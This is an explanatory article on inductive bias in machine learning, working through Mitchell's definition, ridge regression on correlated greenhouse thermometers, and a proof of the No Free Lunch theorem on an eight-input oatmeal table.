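# Ridge regression and the No Free Lunch theorem: why every learning algorithm needs an inductive bias

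## What an inductive bias is

Machine learning programs work out rules from examples. A program's inductive bias is whatever, besides those examples, makes it choose one prediction for a new case over another. Every program that predicts new cases has an inductive bias, though often nobody has written it down. In ridge regression, a statistical method from 1970 for fitting formulas to data, the bias is an explicit penalty on large coefficients in the formula. According to the No Free Lunch theorem, a result from the 1990s, no program does better than chance on cases it has not seen when its performance is averaged evenly over every possible true rule.

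Suppose a gardener measures a seedling at the end of weeks 1, 2 and 3 and finds heights of 2, 4 and 6 centimetres. These three pairs of week and height are the training data. The target function is the unknown true rule that links week to height. A learner is a procedure that takes in training data and returns a rule, such as "height is twice the week number". Generalisation is success on cases outside the training data, here week 4 and later.

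Many learners return a linear model, which multiplies each measured quantity (a feature) by a number (its coefficient) and adds up the results. In "height = 2 × week" the feature is the week and the coefficient is 2. One way to compare coefficients is by squared error, the square of the gap between prediction and truth. A coefficient of 1 predicts 1, 2 and 3 centimetres for the three weeks, but the measured heights are 2, 4 and 6, so the squared errors add up to 1 + 4 + 9 = 14. The total is 3.5 for a coefficient of 1.5 and zero for a coefficient of 2. Least squares chooses the coefficients that minimize this total. If the third measurement had been 7, no single coefficient would have fitted all three weeks, and least squares would have given 31/14, about 2.21, with a total squared error of about 0.36.

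Now for week 4. Twice the week number gives 8 centimetres. But consider the rule

height = 2w + (w − 1)(w − 2)(w − 3),

where w is the week. The added product is zero at weeks 1, 2 and 3, so this rule fits the measurements perfectly too. At week 4 the product equals 6, and the prediction is 14. Subtract the product instead of adding it, and the prediction is 2. Multiply it by any number c, and the prediction is 8 + 6c, which means that for every height one cares to name there is a rule that fits all three measurements exactly and predicts that height. Least squares cannot break the tie, because all these rules have a total squared error of zero. A fourth measurement would remove most of them and leave the same trouble at week 5.

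The gardener will say 8, or a little under. That answer draws on experience with plants, which the three pairs of numbers do not contain. In his lecture notes *Overfitting and Regularization*, Ryan Adams makes the point with two yes-or-no rules. One answers "no" to everything except the training cases that came out "yes", and the other answers "yes" to everything except the training cases that came out "no". Both fit the training data perfectly, but they disagree about every other case.

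### Mitchell's definition

In 1980, the computer scientist Tom Mitchell defined bias broadly as "any basis for choosing one generalization over another", apart from strict consistency with the training examples (quoted in *AI Biases as Asymmetries*, 2025). He gave a sharper definition in 1997 in *Concept Learning and the General-to-Specific Ordering*, a chapter of his textbook *Machine Learning*. A learner's prediction for a new case does not normally follow logically from the data, and Mitchell defined the inductive bias as what one would have to add to the data to make it follow.

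In symbols, let L be the learner, D the training data, x a new case and L(x, D) the prediction. A set of assumptions B counts as the learner's inductive bias if it is minimal and if the following holds whatever the target function, the training data drawn from it and the new case happen to be:

(B ∧ D ∧ x) ⊢ L(x, D).

The sign ∧ means "and", and ⊢ means "logically entails". "Minimal" means that B contains no assertions the entailment doesn't need. Mitchell meant the definition for yes-or-no target functions; *Relational inductive biases on attention mechanisms* (2025) restates it for target functions of any kind, which the seedling example requires. For a learner that only ever fits "height = coefficient × week", B is the assertion that height is a fixed multiple of the week number. Together with the three measurements, B entails a height of 8 centimetres at week 4. Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay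 *Inductive Bias* (2007) gives a smaller example. Someone who has seen only one swan, a white one, and predicts that the next will be white needs the premise that all swans are the same colour.

Mitchell's own example has a man named Aldo, who enjoys his water sport on some days and not on others. Six attributes such as sky, wind and humidity describe a day, which makes 96 possible days. The learner considers 973 rules, each of which demands particular values for some attributes and ignores the rest ("sunny, warm and windy, never mind the humidity"). After four example days, six of those rules still fit. Mitchell then compares three learners:

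- The rote learner stores the examples and looks new days up in memory. If a day is missing, it gives no answer. It has no inductive bias.
- Candidate-Elimination keeps every rule that still fits and answers only where all of them agree. Its bias is the assumption that the true rule is among the 973.
- Find-S uses only the narrowest rule that fits. It has the same bias, plus the assumption that every day is a "no" unless its other knowledge entails a "yes".

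The examples do not include a sunny, warm day with normal humidity, a strong wind, cool water and a changing forecast. All six surviving rules give "yes" for this day, so Candidate-Elimination answers "yes", while the rote learner gives no answer. If the wind is light, the water warm and the forecast steady instead, three of the rules give "yes" and three give "no", so Candidate-Elimination gives no answer, while Find-S returns "no". Each stronger assumption lets the learner classify more days, but those answers may be wrong if the assumption is false.

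Mitchell shows that admitting all 2⁹⁶ possible rules (about 8 × 10²⁸), instead of only the 973 on the list, makes matters worse. For any unseen day, each rule that fits the data has a counterpart that also fits and differs from it only on that day, so the surviving rules split exactly in half. Philosophers will recognise this as Hume's problem of induction. A reader of Yudkowsky's essay correctly objected that, even without any bias, we can learn from a single white swan that at least one swan is white. The rote learner can learn only facts of this kind.

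A program can have an inductive bias without holding beliefs. Candidate-Elimination, for example, has no line of code asserting that the true rule is on the list. Mitchell remarks that the bias exists, in a sense, "only in the eye of us beholders", as an exact description of how the program's answers depend on its data. Saying that a learner has a "preference" is shorthand for the same kind of description.

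### Restrictions and preferences

Mitchell's list of 973 rules is a restriction because it excludes every other rule in advance. He also shows how this restriction can fail. Suppose Aldo enjoys a sunny day and a cloudy day but not a rainy one, and the three days are alike in everything else. No rule on the list can express "sunny or cloudy". The narrowest rule that covers both good days ignores the sky, so it also covers the rainy day. No rule on the list fits all three days, and more examples cannot change that.

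A preference ranks the rules without excluding any, and the learner returns the highest-ranked rule that fits the data. ID3, a program that learns decision trees (branching sequences of questions), can represent every possible rule, but Mitchell (1997) writes in the slides for his textbook that it is "not really" unbiased, because it favours short trees.

In the seedling example, the prediction depends on how the learner ranks formulas. Suppose it can use any formula with a constant and terms in w, w² and w³. If it prefers the fewest terms, it chooses 2w and predicts 8 for week 4. If it prefers the smallest sum of squared coefficients, including the constant, it chooses roughly 0.68 + 0.75w + 0.68w² − 0.11w³, a slightly bent curve that predicts about 7.3. The squared coefficients of this curve add up to about 1.5, against 4 for the straight line. Both preferences look sensible, and both formulas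 fit all three measurements exactly. Ridge regression uses the second kind of ranking, but it also accepts a less exact fit to the training data in return for smaller coefficients.

*Technical Note: Bias and the Quantification of Stability* traces the distinction between restrictions and preferences to Rendell, who in 1986 wrote of "exclusive" and "preferential" bias. Opinion now leans towards preferences. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025), which calls them "soft" biases, argues that restrictions are unnecessary and arguably undesirable, because enough data can overrule a preference but no amount of data can bring back a rule that the designer has excluded.

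That seems right when nobody knows which restriction to impose, but when somebody does, a restriction can greatly reduce the data a learner needs. Gordon and desJardins (1995), in *Evaluation and Selection of Biases in Machine Learning*, imagine a learner that has seen a small blue cube stay put on a table and a small red sphere roll off. If the learner can use only shape, it will correctly predict from these two examples that a blue sphere rolls off. A learner that favours size and colour over shape fits the same examples but gets the blue sphere wrong. Its bias is only a preference, so making a bias soft does not by itself prevent errors when data are scarce.

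### Priors

A ranking puts one rule above another, and probabilities also show how far above. A prior is a probability distribution over the possible truths before the data come in, and Bayesian statisticians update it with each observation. Yudkowsky proposes a more general view than Mitchell's, in which an inductive bias is a prior over whole sequences of observations. In his example, someone draws balls without replacement from an urn of ten, each red or white. The first three are red, and the prior determines how likely the fourth is to be red.

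| Belief about the urn before any draw | Chance that the first ball is red | Chance that the fourth is red, after three reds |
|---|---|---|
| It holds exactly 5 red and 5 white balls | 1/2 | 2/7 |
| Each ball is red with the same unknown chance, which could equally be anything from 0 to 1 | 1/2 | 4/5 |
| A monkey threw in each ball independently, red with chance 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |

In the first row, seven balls remain and two are red. In the second, three reds in a row make a high chance of red more plausible, and averaging over the possible chances gives (3 + 1)/(3 + 2), by Laplace's rule of succession. In the third, the balls' colors are independent, so the first three give no information about the fourth.

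The first two priors agree on each ball's chance of being red before any are drawn, but the same evidence then moves their predictions in opposite directions. The inductive bias is how a prior's predictions change with the evidence. Under the third prior they never change, however many balls are drawn. Yudkowsky says the same of a maximum-entropy prior, which is spread as evenly as possible over all sequences. Strictly, that prior corresponds to a monkey with even odds, but the draws are independent for both monkeys, so earlier draws don't change the prediction for later ones. He adds that a stronger bias speeds up learning if it favours sequences that really occur, and is worse than no bias otherwise. If the urn did hold five of each colour and the first three balls drawn were red, someone with the second prior would give the next ball an 80 per cent chance of being red, when the true chance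 is 29 per cent.

Statisticians who avoid priors still have an inductive bias. According to *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026), Bayesians state the bias at the start, while frequentists (statisticians who test hypotheses without assigning them prior probabilities) introduce it as they go, by choosing which hypotheses to test and in what order. Stating the assumption at the start makes it easier to find but does not make it true, and *Solomonoff induction* (2026) recommends asking what kind of data a given prior suits.

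### Two other meanings of "bias"

In statistics, an estimator's bias is its average value over all the data sets that chance might have produced, minus the true value. Suppose the seedling grows 2 centimetres a week and the ruler's errors average zero. The least-squares coefficient then averages 2, so its statistical bias is zero. A procedure that always reports nine tenths of that coefficient averages 1.8, so its statistical bias is −0.2.

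Mitchell warns in a footnote against confusing inductive bias with statistical bias. Statistical bias is always undesirable, though one may accept it in exchange for something else. An inductive bias helps or harms depending on whether it matches the target function. The appendix to *How to Shift Bias* connects the two in a small model in which a learner guesses zeros and ones. When the inductive bias is at full strength, the statistical bias is 0 if the inductive bias favors the right answer and 1, the maximum, if it favors the wrong one. Ridge regression has both kinds of bias. Its preference for small coefficients is an inductive bias, and it makes the estimates too small on average, which is a statistical bias.

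In everyday use, "bias" means prejudice. *Bias in Machine Learning* (2020) opens with press and scientific reports of "sexist" and "discriminatory" systems, then sorts the word's many uses into a taxonomy. An inductive bias can contribute to unfair treatment, as when a lender's program favours rules that use an applicant's address. But the argument that learning requires bias applies only to the narrow sense of the word, some basis for choosing among rules that fit the data equally well, and it does not justify any particular choice.

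### Ridge regression and the No Free Lunch theorem

Adams covers ridge regression and the No Free Lunch theorem in the same set of notes. Ridge regression expresses a preference as a formula, with a number λ that sets its strength, so anyone can read the preference, change it or switch it off. The theorem is about preferences in general. David Poole and Alan Mackworth give a version of it in *Limitations*, a section of their textbook. Given any two predictors, and considering all the target functions that agree with the training data, the first predictor beats the second on the unseen cases for exactly as many functions as the second beats the first, even if the second guesses at random. So no preference gives an advantage unless one assumes that some target functions are more likely than others. Poole and Mackworth conclude that learning works because they are not all equally likely. The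 ridge penalty amounts to one specific claim about which are more likely. The theorem shows that some such claim is necessary but gives no reason to choose this one.

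## Ridge regression on two nearly identical predictors

Suppose the gardener hangs a thermometer at each end of the greenhouse and uses both readings to predict how much a plant grows in a day. The readings rise and fall together, with a correlation of 0.99. The linear model is

growth = b₁ × (first thermometer) + b₂ × (second thermometer).

The gardener subtracts each variable's average from its readings, so the formula needs no constant term. The gardener then rescales each thermometer's readings so that their squares add up to 1 over the training days, because the ridge penalty depends on the units.

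Write X for the table of readings, with one row per day and one column per thermometer, and y for the list of growth figures. Least squares needs only two summaries of them. XᵀX holds the products of the readings with one another, added up over the days, and Xᵀy holds their products with growth:

XᵀX = [[1, 0.99], [0.99, 1]], Xᵀy = (2.00, 1.98).

The least-squares coefficients solve XᵀXb = Xᵀy, which here means b₁ + 0.99b₂ = 2.00 and 0.99b₁ + b₂ = 1.98. The solution is (2, 0), so growth seems to depend only on the first thermometer. If Xᵀy had been (1.98, 2.00), the solution would have been (0, 2), and growth would have seemed to depend only on the second.

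If the true coefficients are (1, 1) and daily growth has normally distributed noise with variance 0.01, least squares puts the two coefficients at least this far apart in about one data set in six. Both answers predict the same growth on days when the thermometers agree, but very different growth on a day when one end is warm and the other cold.

The same problem occurs in real data. Sharma, Liu and colleagues (2026) predicted the temperature at which materials become superconducting from 81 features of their chemical composition in *The limits of interpretability in multiple linear regression*. Two of the features, the mean and the geometric mean of the atomic mass, carry nearly the same information, yet least squares gave them coefficients of opposite sign. With 810 training cases, many coefficients varied from sample to sample by at least their own average size. The usual measure of this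 problem is the variance inflation factor, 1/(1 − R²), where R² is the share of one feature's variation that the other features account for. A common rule of thumb treats anything above 10 as severe. The factor is about 50 for the two thermometers and reached about 10,000 for one of the superconductor features.

### The penalty and the formula

Ridge regression minimises the sum of squared errors plus λ times the sum of squared coefficients. With one coefficient the calculus is short. For the seedling that measured 2, 4 and 6 centimetres in weeks 1, 2 and 3, the quantity to minimise is

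(2 − b)² + (4 − 2b)² + (6 − 3b)² + λb² = 56 − 56b + (14 + λ)b².

The ridge objective is smallest at b = 28/(14 + λ). With λ = 0, b is 2, the least-squares answer. With λ = 1, b is 1.87, and the prediction for week 4 drops from 8 centimetres to about 7.5.

The general case goes the same way. In matrix notation the penalised sum is

(y − Xb)ᵀ(y − Xb) + λbᵀb = yᵀy − 2bᵀXᵀy + bᵀ(XᵀX + λI)b,

where I is the identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Setting the derivative with respect to b to zero gives −2Xᵀy + 2(XᵀX + λI)b = 0, and so

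b = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹Xᵀy.

Ding (2024), in *Linear Model and Extensions*, checks that this point is a minimum. For any positive λ, the penalised sum curves upwards in every direction, so it has exactly one lowest point. This holds even if the two thermometers always agree, when least squares has infinitely many solutions. Ridge then gives the two predictors equal coefficients, as Hastie (2020) points out in *Ridge Regularizaton*.

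In the greenhouse example, setting λ = 0.1 changes the equations to 1.10b₁ + 0.99b₂ = 2.00 and 0.99b₁ + 1.10b₂ = 1.98. The solution is about (1.04, 0.86). With the other data set it is about (0.86, 1.04), so the large shift in weight from one thermometer to the other has nearly disappeared.

| λ | Ridge coefficients | Sum of their squares | Squared error added on the training data |
|---|---|---|---|
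| 0 | (2.00, 0.00) | 4.00 | 0 |
| 0.01 | (1.50, 0.50) | 2.48 | 0.005 |
| 0.1 | (1.04, 0.86) | 1.83 | 0.026 |
| 1 | (0.68, 0.66) | 0.89 | 0.465 |
| 10 | (0.17, 0.16) | 0.06 | 2.79 |

Raising λ from 0 to 0.1 more than halves the sum of squared coefficients and worsens the fit by less than the noise from three typical days. Above 0.1, the fit worsens quickly because the penalty starts to shrink the sum of the two coefficients, which the data determine well.

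### Where the method came from

The American statistician Arthur Hoerl suggested the formula in a chemical engineering journal in 1962 and worked out its theory with Robert Kennard of the chemical company DuPont. The main statement of it is Hoerl and Kennard (1970), *Ridge Regression*, where λ appears as k. The name comes from a resemblance to Hoerl's earlier way of charting quadratic response functions, which describe how the output of a process depends on its settings. Engineers wanted to use fitted formulas to control a plant, but with correlated inputs the least-squares coefficients often made no sense as physics or chemistry. One alternative was to treat the fitted formula as a black box and warn people not to interpret single coefficients, a warning Hoerl and Kennard dismissed as "a useless caution in practice". Another was to drop some of the inputs, but then the fitted formula could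 not be used to decide how to set them.

Hoerl and Kennard took a while to publish their work on ridge regression. Marquardt, an engineer at DuPont, recalled in *This Week's Citation Classic* in 1982 that Kennard had circulated a long memorandum inside the company in mid-1963 with virtually all the theoretical results in it. Marquardt held back a related paper of his own so that theirs could come out first, and he believed his "methods of persuasion" had got them to submit about a year earlier.

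Mathematicians had meanwhile arrived at the same penalty while working on inverse problems, which involve inferring causes from measured effects. Small measurement errors can change the answer to such a problem greatly. According to *Low Complexity Regularization of Linear Inverse Problems* (2014), the Russian mathematician Andrey Tikhonov laid the foundations in 1943 and introduced the penalised form in 1963. Ding dates the penalty itself to 1943. *Modern Regularization Methods for Inverse Problems* (2018) describes ridge regression as a related idea for statistical data, alongside the work of Tikhonov and of Phillips, who developed a similar approach in the West. Who deserves the credit therefore depends partly on one's field. *The Raise Regression* (2021) mentions a 2001 argument in Tikhonov's favour, but notes that most references name Hoerl and Kennard. According to *Bayesian Regularization*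 (2019), Hoerl and Kennard contributed an account of the estimator's statistical properties.

### Shrinkage by direction

Ridge shrinks some parts of a solution more than others. Any pair of coefficients is a multiple of (1, 1) plus a multiple of (1, −1), and the least-squares answer (2, 0) is (1, 1) + (1, −1). The (1, 1) part describes how growth responds when both thermometers rise together, and the (1, −1) part how it responds to a gap between them.

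Multiplying XᵀX by (1, 1) gives 1.99 × (1, 1), and multiplying it by (1, −1) gives 0.01 × (1, −1). Vectors that a matrix only scales are its eigenvectors, and the scaling factors, here 1.99 and 0.01, are its eigenvalues. Each eigenvalue measures how much the training data varied in the direction of its eigenvector. The first is large because the two thermometers usually rose and fell together, and the second is small because their readings rarely differed by much.

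Now write b̂ for the least-squares solution. Since Xᵀy = XᵀXb̂, the ridge solution equals (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹XᵀXb̂. Along an eigenvector with eigenvalue s, the matrix XᵀX multiplies by s and the inverse divides by s + λ. Ridge therefore multiplies that part of the least-squares answer by

s/(s + λ).

With λ = 0.1, the factor is 1.99/2.09 = 0.952 for the shared part and 0.01/0.11 = 0.091 for the gap part. Adding 0.952 × (1, 1) and 0.091 × (1, −1) gives (1.04, 0.86) again. In the seedling example, s was 14, so the coefficient was 2 × 14/(14 + λ).

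So ridge shrinks most where the data carry the least information. Moving the coefficients from (2, 0) to (1, 1) adds only 0.02 to the squared error on the training data. Moving them just as far at right angles, to (3, 1), adds 3.98, 199 times as much. A moderate penalty can therefore override the data about the gap while barely changing what they establish about overall warmth. Hoerl and Kennard had observed more generally that the more correlated the predictors are, the further one can move from the least-squares answer without much loss of fit. They chose to move in the direction that shortens the coefficient vector.

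### Other ways to write the same penalty

The penalty is equivalent to a limit on the length of the coefficient vector. The ridge solution for λ = 0.1, whose squared coefficients add up to 1.83, has the smallest squared error of all pairs whose squares add up to 1.83 or less. If another such pair fitted better, its penalty would be no larger, so its penalised sum would be lower than the minimum. *Elliptical Insights* (2013) illustrates this geometrically. Pairs with equal squared error form ellipses around (2, 0), pairs of equal length form circles around (0, 0), and the ridge solution lies where an ellipse just touches the limiting circle. In the greenhouse example, the ellipses are about 14 times as long as they are wide and stretch along the gap direction.

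Ridge regression is also equivalent to ordinary least squares with invented data added. Columbia University's lecture notes *Inductive bias and regularization* (2023) treat the penalty as squared error on "fake examples", one for each coefficient. For λ = 0.1, the gardener would add two imaginary days. On one, the first thermometer reads √0.1, or about 0.32, above its average, while the second thermometer and the plant's growth are exactly average. On the other, the thermometers are swapped. Least squares on the enlarged table gives coefficients of (1.04, 0.86). This version of ridge is the easiest to dispute, since anyone can ask whether such days are believable. The thermometers disagree on them but growth does not change, and the real data contain almost no such days.

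Bayesian statisticians reach the formula from a prior. Suppose that, before any data come in, each coefficient has a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance ρ, and that the noise is normal with variance σ². By Bayes' rule, the probability density of b given the data is proportional to

exp{ −[(y − Xb)ᵀ(y − Xb) + (σ²/ρ)bᵀb] / 2σ² }.

The expression in square brackets is the ridge sum with λ = σ²/ρ, so the ridge coefficients are the most probable ones. Because the density is normal, they are also its mean. *Inference in High-Dimensional Time Series Regression Models* (2026) derives from this that no other estimate has a lower average squared error under that prior. Conversely, choosing λ means choosing a prior variance of σ²/λ. In the greenhouse, this variance is 0.01/0.1 = 0.1, a standard deviation of 0.32. Under that prior, a coefficient of 1 would be quite surprising. Someone who considers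 a coefficient of 1 ordinary, and so sets the prior variance to 1, would use λ = 0.01.

### When the preference is right

In a worked example one can stipulate the truth and see how the estimates do. Let the noise variance be 0.01 again. The mean squared error is the squared distance between the estimated and the true coefficients, averaged over all the data sets that the noise might produce. It is the sum of the variance and the squared statistical bias, and Ding derives both for ridge regression:

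variance = σ² Σ s/(s + λ)²

squared statistical bias = λ² Σ γ²/(s + λ)².

The sums run over the eigenvectors, and γ is the component of the true coefficient vector along each one. When λ = 0, the statistical bias is zero and the variance is σ² Σ 1/s = 0.01 × (1/1.99 + 1/0.01) = 1.005. Nearly all of this variance comes from the gap direction.

| Method and true coefficients | Variance | Squared statistical bias | Mean squared error |
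|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares, any truth | 1.005 | 0 | 1.005 |
| Ridge with λ = 0.1, truth (1, 1) | 0.0128 | 0.0046 | 0.017 |
| Ridge with λ = 0.1, truth (1, −1) | 0.0128 | 1.653 | 1.67 |

If growth depends on overall warmth, ridge regression's error is about 1/58 that of least squares. If growth depends on the temperature difference between the two ends, as it might with a draught, ridge's error is two thirds larger than that of least squares. The formula, the penalty and the noise are the same in both cases.

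Ridge gives (1, 1) and (1, −1) the same penalty, because the squares add up to 2 in both cases, and the normal prior makes them equally probable. But ridge favours small values for whatever the data barely determine, which here is the gap between the two coefficients. That gap is zero when the true coefficients are (1, 1). When they are (1, −1), the gap accounts for the whole effect, and ridge shrinks it to 9 per cent of its size.

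The damage is hard to see on ordinary days, when the two readings nearly agree. Summed over the training days, the expected squared error of the fitted values is 0.020 for least squares, 0.018 for ridge if the truth is (1, 1), and 0.026 for ridge if it is (1, −1). If a heater then fails at one end, the first reading might be 1 above average and the second 1 below. If the truth is (1, −1), growth is then 2 above average, but ridge predicts only about 0.18 above. If the truth is (1, 1), growth is exactly average, and ridge is typically off by about 0.13 and least squares by about 1.4.

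When Sharma and colleagues applied ridge to the superconductor data with a penalty that corresponds to λ = 0.1 here, the coefficients became much steadier, and most took the sign of their feature's own correlation with the outcome. When they gave least squares twenty times as much data instead, the sampling variation fell, but near-duplicate features kept their opposite signs. This suggests that the best linear formula for those data contains differences between near-duplicates, and that the ridge coefficients are further from it. They also found that changing the penalty strength can drastically change the pattern of ridge coefficients while the predictions stay about equally good, and they warn against reading the coefficients as measures of physical importance.

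*Prior knowledge and overfitting* (Grosse, 2013) concludes that the ridge penalty encodes how the algorithm goes wrong rather than where good solutions lie. Grosse simulated a linear model with 100 features and centred the penalty on the negatives of the true coefficients instead of on zero. With few training cases, this did worse than no penalty. But at around 100 cases, it still prevented the enormous coefficients that unpenalised regression produces, and it continued to do better than no penalty with more cases.

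The greenhouse example partly supports him. If the true coefficients are (1, 1) and the penalty pulls towards (−1, −1), the mean squared error is 0.031, still far below the 1.005 of least squares. But this false target is harmless only because its two coefficients are equal, as the true ones are. If the truth is (1, −1) and the penalty pulls towards (−1, 1), the error is 6.6. A false target adds little error in directions the data determine well, but it can add a lot in directions they leave open. In Grosse's simulation, the noise in the open directions was presumably so large that almost any moderate target reduced the error. Assuming that the noise there is larger than the true effect is still an assumption about the truth, though a much weaker one than assuming that the coefficients are near zero.

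Other targets can do better than zero. Langseth, Hellton and Hammer (2026), in *LLM knowledge for improved Out-of-Distribution Tabular Prediction*, asked large language models to guess the coefficients for five data sets and shrank towards the guesses. On populations different from the one in the training data, this beat shrinking towards zero for four of the five data sets, reducing squared error by up to 7.9 per cent. Guesses with shuffled features or flipped signs did not bring the same gain, so the content of the target mattered. The paper describes the usual target of zero as a statement of ignorance. That fairly describes why people choose it, but in the greenhouse example zero affects the estimates as definitely as any other target would.

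### What ridge and least squares assume

Hoerl and Kennard acknowledged that their method rests on an assumption. They proved that some positive λ always beats least squares on mean squared error. Even when the true coefficients are (1, −1), any λ up to about 0.02 does. But the range of λ that helps depends on the unknown coefficients and narrows towards zero as they grow. They wrote that it therefore seemed impossible to pick a λ that is sure to help without an upper limit on the length of the true coefficient vector, and concluded that using a biased estimator "implies some prior bound on the regression vector". They did not think this was much of an obstacle, because real coefficients are never infinite and people who know a process usually know roughly what is reasonable, but they accepted that it ruled out a fully automatic procedure.

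Suppose the true coefficients for the greenhouse add up to 2. Ridge with λ = 0.1 then beats least squares as long as they differ by less than about 1.55. This covers everything from (1.77, 0.23) to (0.23, 1.77), but not (2, 0), where only one thermometer has an effect. Marquardt noted that for every such data set, the biased estimators do not improve on least squares for some orientations of the true coefficient vector. He still thought they had "a better batting average", and that all good modelling has to impose prior information explicitly, either in the design of the experiment or in the analysis. Heating one end of the greenhouse at a time would do this through the design, because it would raise the eigenvalue of 0.01 and so reduce the effect of the penalty.

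Least squares has an inductive bias too, even though it sets no limit on the size of the coefficients. Its statistical bias is zero only if growth is a linear function of the readings, which Hoerl and Kennard also assume. Suppose the plants grow fastest at 24 degrees and more slowly on either side. No values of b₁ and b₂ can express this, with or without a penalty. In Mitchell's terms, the linear form is a restriction, like his list of 973 rules. The model allows any fixed function of the measurements as a feature, so the gardener can add the square of the temperature, and least squares will then fit a curve. It still excludes every rule that the chosen features cannot express, however many days of data the gardener collects.

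## The No Free Lunch theorem on a table of eight inputs

In the greenhouse, the ridge penalty helped when growth depended on overall warmth and hurt when growth depended on the gap between the two ends. The No Free Lunch theorem shows that, for yes-or-no predictions, no learner outperforms the others whatever the truth is. A table of eight inputs is enough to show why.

*The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) uses bowls of oatmeal as an example. A bowl is hot or cold, bright or dull, and reeking or not, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 kinds. A target function labels each kind as tasty or not, so there are 2⁸ = 256 target functions. Suppose someone has tried six kinds and liked none of them. The two untried kinds are both hot and bright, and only one of them reeks. Of the 256 target functions, 252 contradict at least one of the six observations. The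 other four appear below, with the errors of three possible predictions on the two untried kinds.

| True verdict on the untried kinds | Prediction: neither is tasty | Prediction: only the reeking one is tasty | Prediction: both are tasty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither is tasty | 0 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Only the reeking one is tasty | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Only the odourless one is tasty | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Both are tasty | 1 | 1/2 | 0 |
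| Average | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

Every column contains one 0, one 1 and two halves, even though most people would make the first prediction after six bad bowls and the third looks perverse. A column for the one remaining prediction, that only the odourless kind is tasty, would contain the same values.

### The theorem and its proof

A target function assigns a label of 0 or 1 to each of n inputs. A learner is given the labels of m of these inputs, where m < n, and predicts the labels of the other u = n − m. Under zero-one loss, its off-training-set error is the fraction of those u predictions that are wrong. The theorem is that for every learner and every choice of the m training inputs, this error averaged over all 2ⁿ target functions is exactly 1/2.

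To prove it, fix the training labels. That settles the learner's u predictions, because it has nothing else to work from. The target functions that agree with the training labels can differ only on the unseen inputs, and there are 2ᵘ of them, one for each possible string of u labels. How many of these strings disagree with the predictions in exactly j places? There are

C(u, j) = u! / (j! (u − j)!)

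ways to choose the j places, and this number does not depend on what the predictions are. So every learner makes no mistakes for the same number of target functions, one mistake for the same number, and so on. Since C(u, j) = C(u, u − j), the average number of mistakes is u/2, which is an error of 1/2. The same holds for each of the 2ᵐ ways to label the training inputs, and therefore for all 2ⁿ target functions together.

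In the oatmeal example, there are 64 ways to label the six bowls, and four target functions match each labeling. Any learner's error on the other two inputs is 0 for 64 of the 256 functions, 1/2 for 128 and 1 for 64, so the average is 1/2. With k possible labels instead of two, the average error is 1 − 1/k by the same count, the same as random guessing.

More training data does not lower the average error. With 20 yes-or-no attributes there are 1,048,576 inputs. A learner trained on a million of them still has an error of 1/2 on the remaining 48,576, averaged over all target functions. The error is also close to 1/2 for almost every individual function, lying between 49 and 51 per cent for all but about one in 100,000.

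Predicting one day at a time makes no difference either. Sterkenburg and Grünwald imagine somebody who guesses each morning whether the oatmeal will be tasty, knowing only how it was on earlier days. Over three days there are eight possible histories and 2⁷ = 128 rules for guessing from earlier days. Each rule makes no mistakes in one history, one mistake in three histories, two mistakes in three, and three mistakes in one.

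### What the proof assumes

The learner has to work from the training data alone. Suppose a friend has tried the reeking bowl and truthfully reports on it. A learner that uses the report always gets that bowl right and gets the other bowl right half the time, so its average error is 1/4. Something similar happens when a designer who knows a lot about oatmeal picks the learner, because the choice then carries information about the target function.

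The theorem requires that error be measured only on unseen inputs. If all eight inputs count, a learner that remembers the six verdicts and guesses the rest has an average error of 1/8, while one that contradicts all six has 7/8. Wolpert argued that off-training-set error is the more natural measure of generalisation, and he has a point for a noiseless table, where the learner can simply look up the answers it has seen. Most of learning theory nevertheless counts seen inputs too. As Sterkenburg and Grünwald note, when labels are noisy there is still something to learn about an input after seeing it.

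Finally, the theorem gives every target function equal weight. If "neither is tasty" instead has a weight of 0.4 and the other three verdicts 0.2 each, the three predictions in the table have average errors of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6. Equal weights are sufficient for every prediction to have an average error of 1/2, but they are not strictly necessary. If "neither" and "both" have weights of 0.4 each and the two mixed verdicts 0.1 each, the average error is still 1/2 for every prediction, because each untried bowl, taken by itself, still has an even chance of being tasty. The result depends on those even chances, and most ways of weighting the functions change them.

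Zero-one loss matters as well. The counting argument treats all mistakes alike, and under squared error the theorem needs a different form.

### Wolpert's theorem and Schaffer's conservation law

Wolpert credits the name "no free lunch" to the computer scientist D. Haussler. In *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms*, Wolpert (1996) proved the result in a much more general setting than the table, where targets can be noisy and some inputs can occur more often than others. The proof requires only a uniform average over all possible relationships between inputs and labels. The website *No Free Lunch Theorems* lists several versions, and the equivalence between algorithms holds whether one fixes the training data themselves or only the number of examples.

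He also drew an awkward consequence for learning theory. Even if a learner chooses from a small set of simple rules and makes few errors on a large training set, one cannot conclude, without assumptions about the target, that its off-training-set error is probably small. Imagine a learner with only two rules, "every kind is tasty" and "no kind is tasty", which has seen 20 of the million inputs, all with the same label. If all target functions are equally likely, the chance of such a streak is 1 in 524,288. Any streak that does occur is luck, and the rule that fits it fails on about half of the remaining inputs. The usual guarantees of learning theory are still correct, because they limit how often such streaks mislead a learner, not the probability that a streak is misleading once it has occurred.

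Schaffer (1994), in *A Conservation Law for Generalization Performance*, stated essentially the same mathematics as a balance in which good performance in some learning situations must be offset by an equal amount of bad performance in others. The eight bowls illustrate this for an ordinary, sensible learner that sees three kinds, chosen at random, and predicts their majority verdict for the other five. The table groups the target functions by how unevenly they split the eight bowls between the two verdicts. Its last column is the learner's advantage over an error of 1/2, multiplied by the number of functions in the group.

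| Split of the eight true verdicts | Target functions | Average error of the majority learner | Total gain over chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8–0 | 2 | 0 | +1 |
| 7–1 | 16 | 0.125 | +6 |
| 6–2 | 56 | 0.357 | +8 |
| 5–3 | 112 | 0.554 | −6 |
| 4–4 | 70 | 0.629 | −9 |
| All | 256 | 0.5 | 0 |

The learner gains 15 in total on the 74 most lopsided functions and loses 15 in total on the other 182. When exactly four of the eight kinds are tasty, for example, it loses because each tasty bowl among the first three leaves fewer among the rest, as with the urn of five red and five white balls. The majority learner's inductive bias is the assumption that the truth is lopsided.

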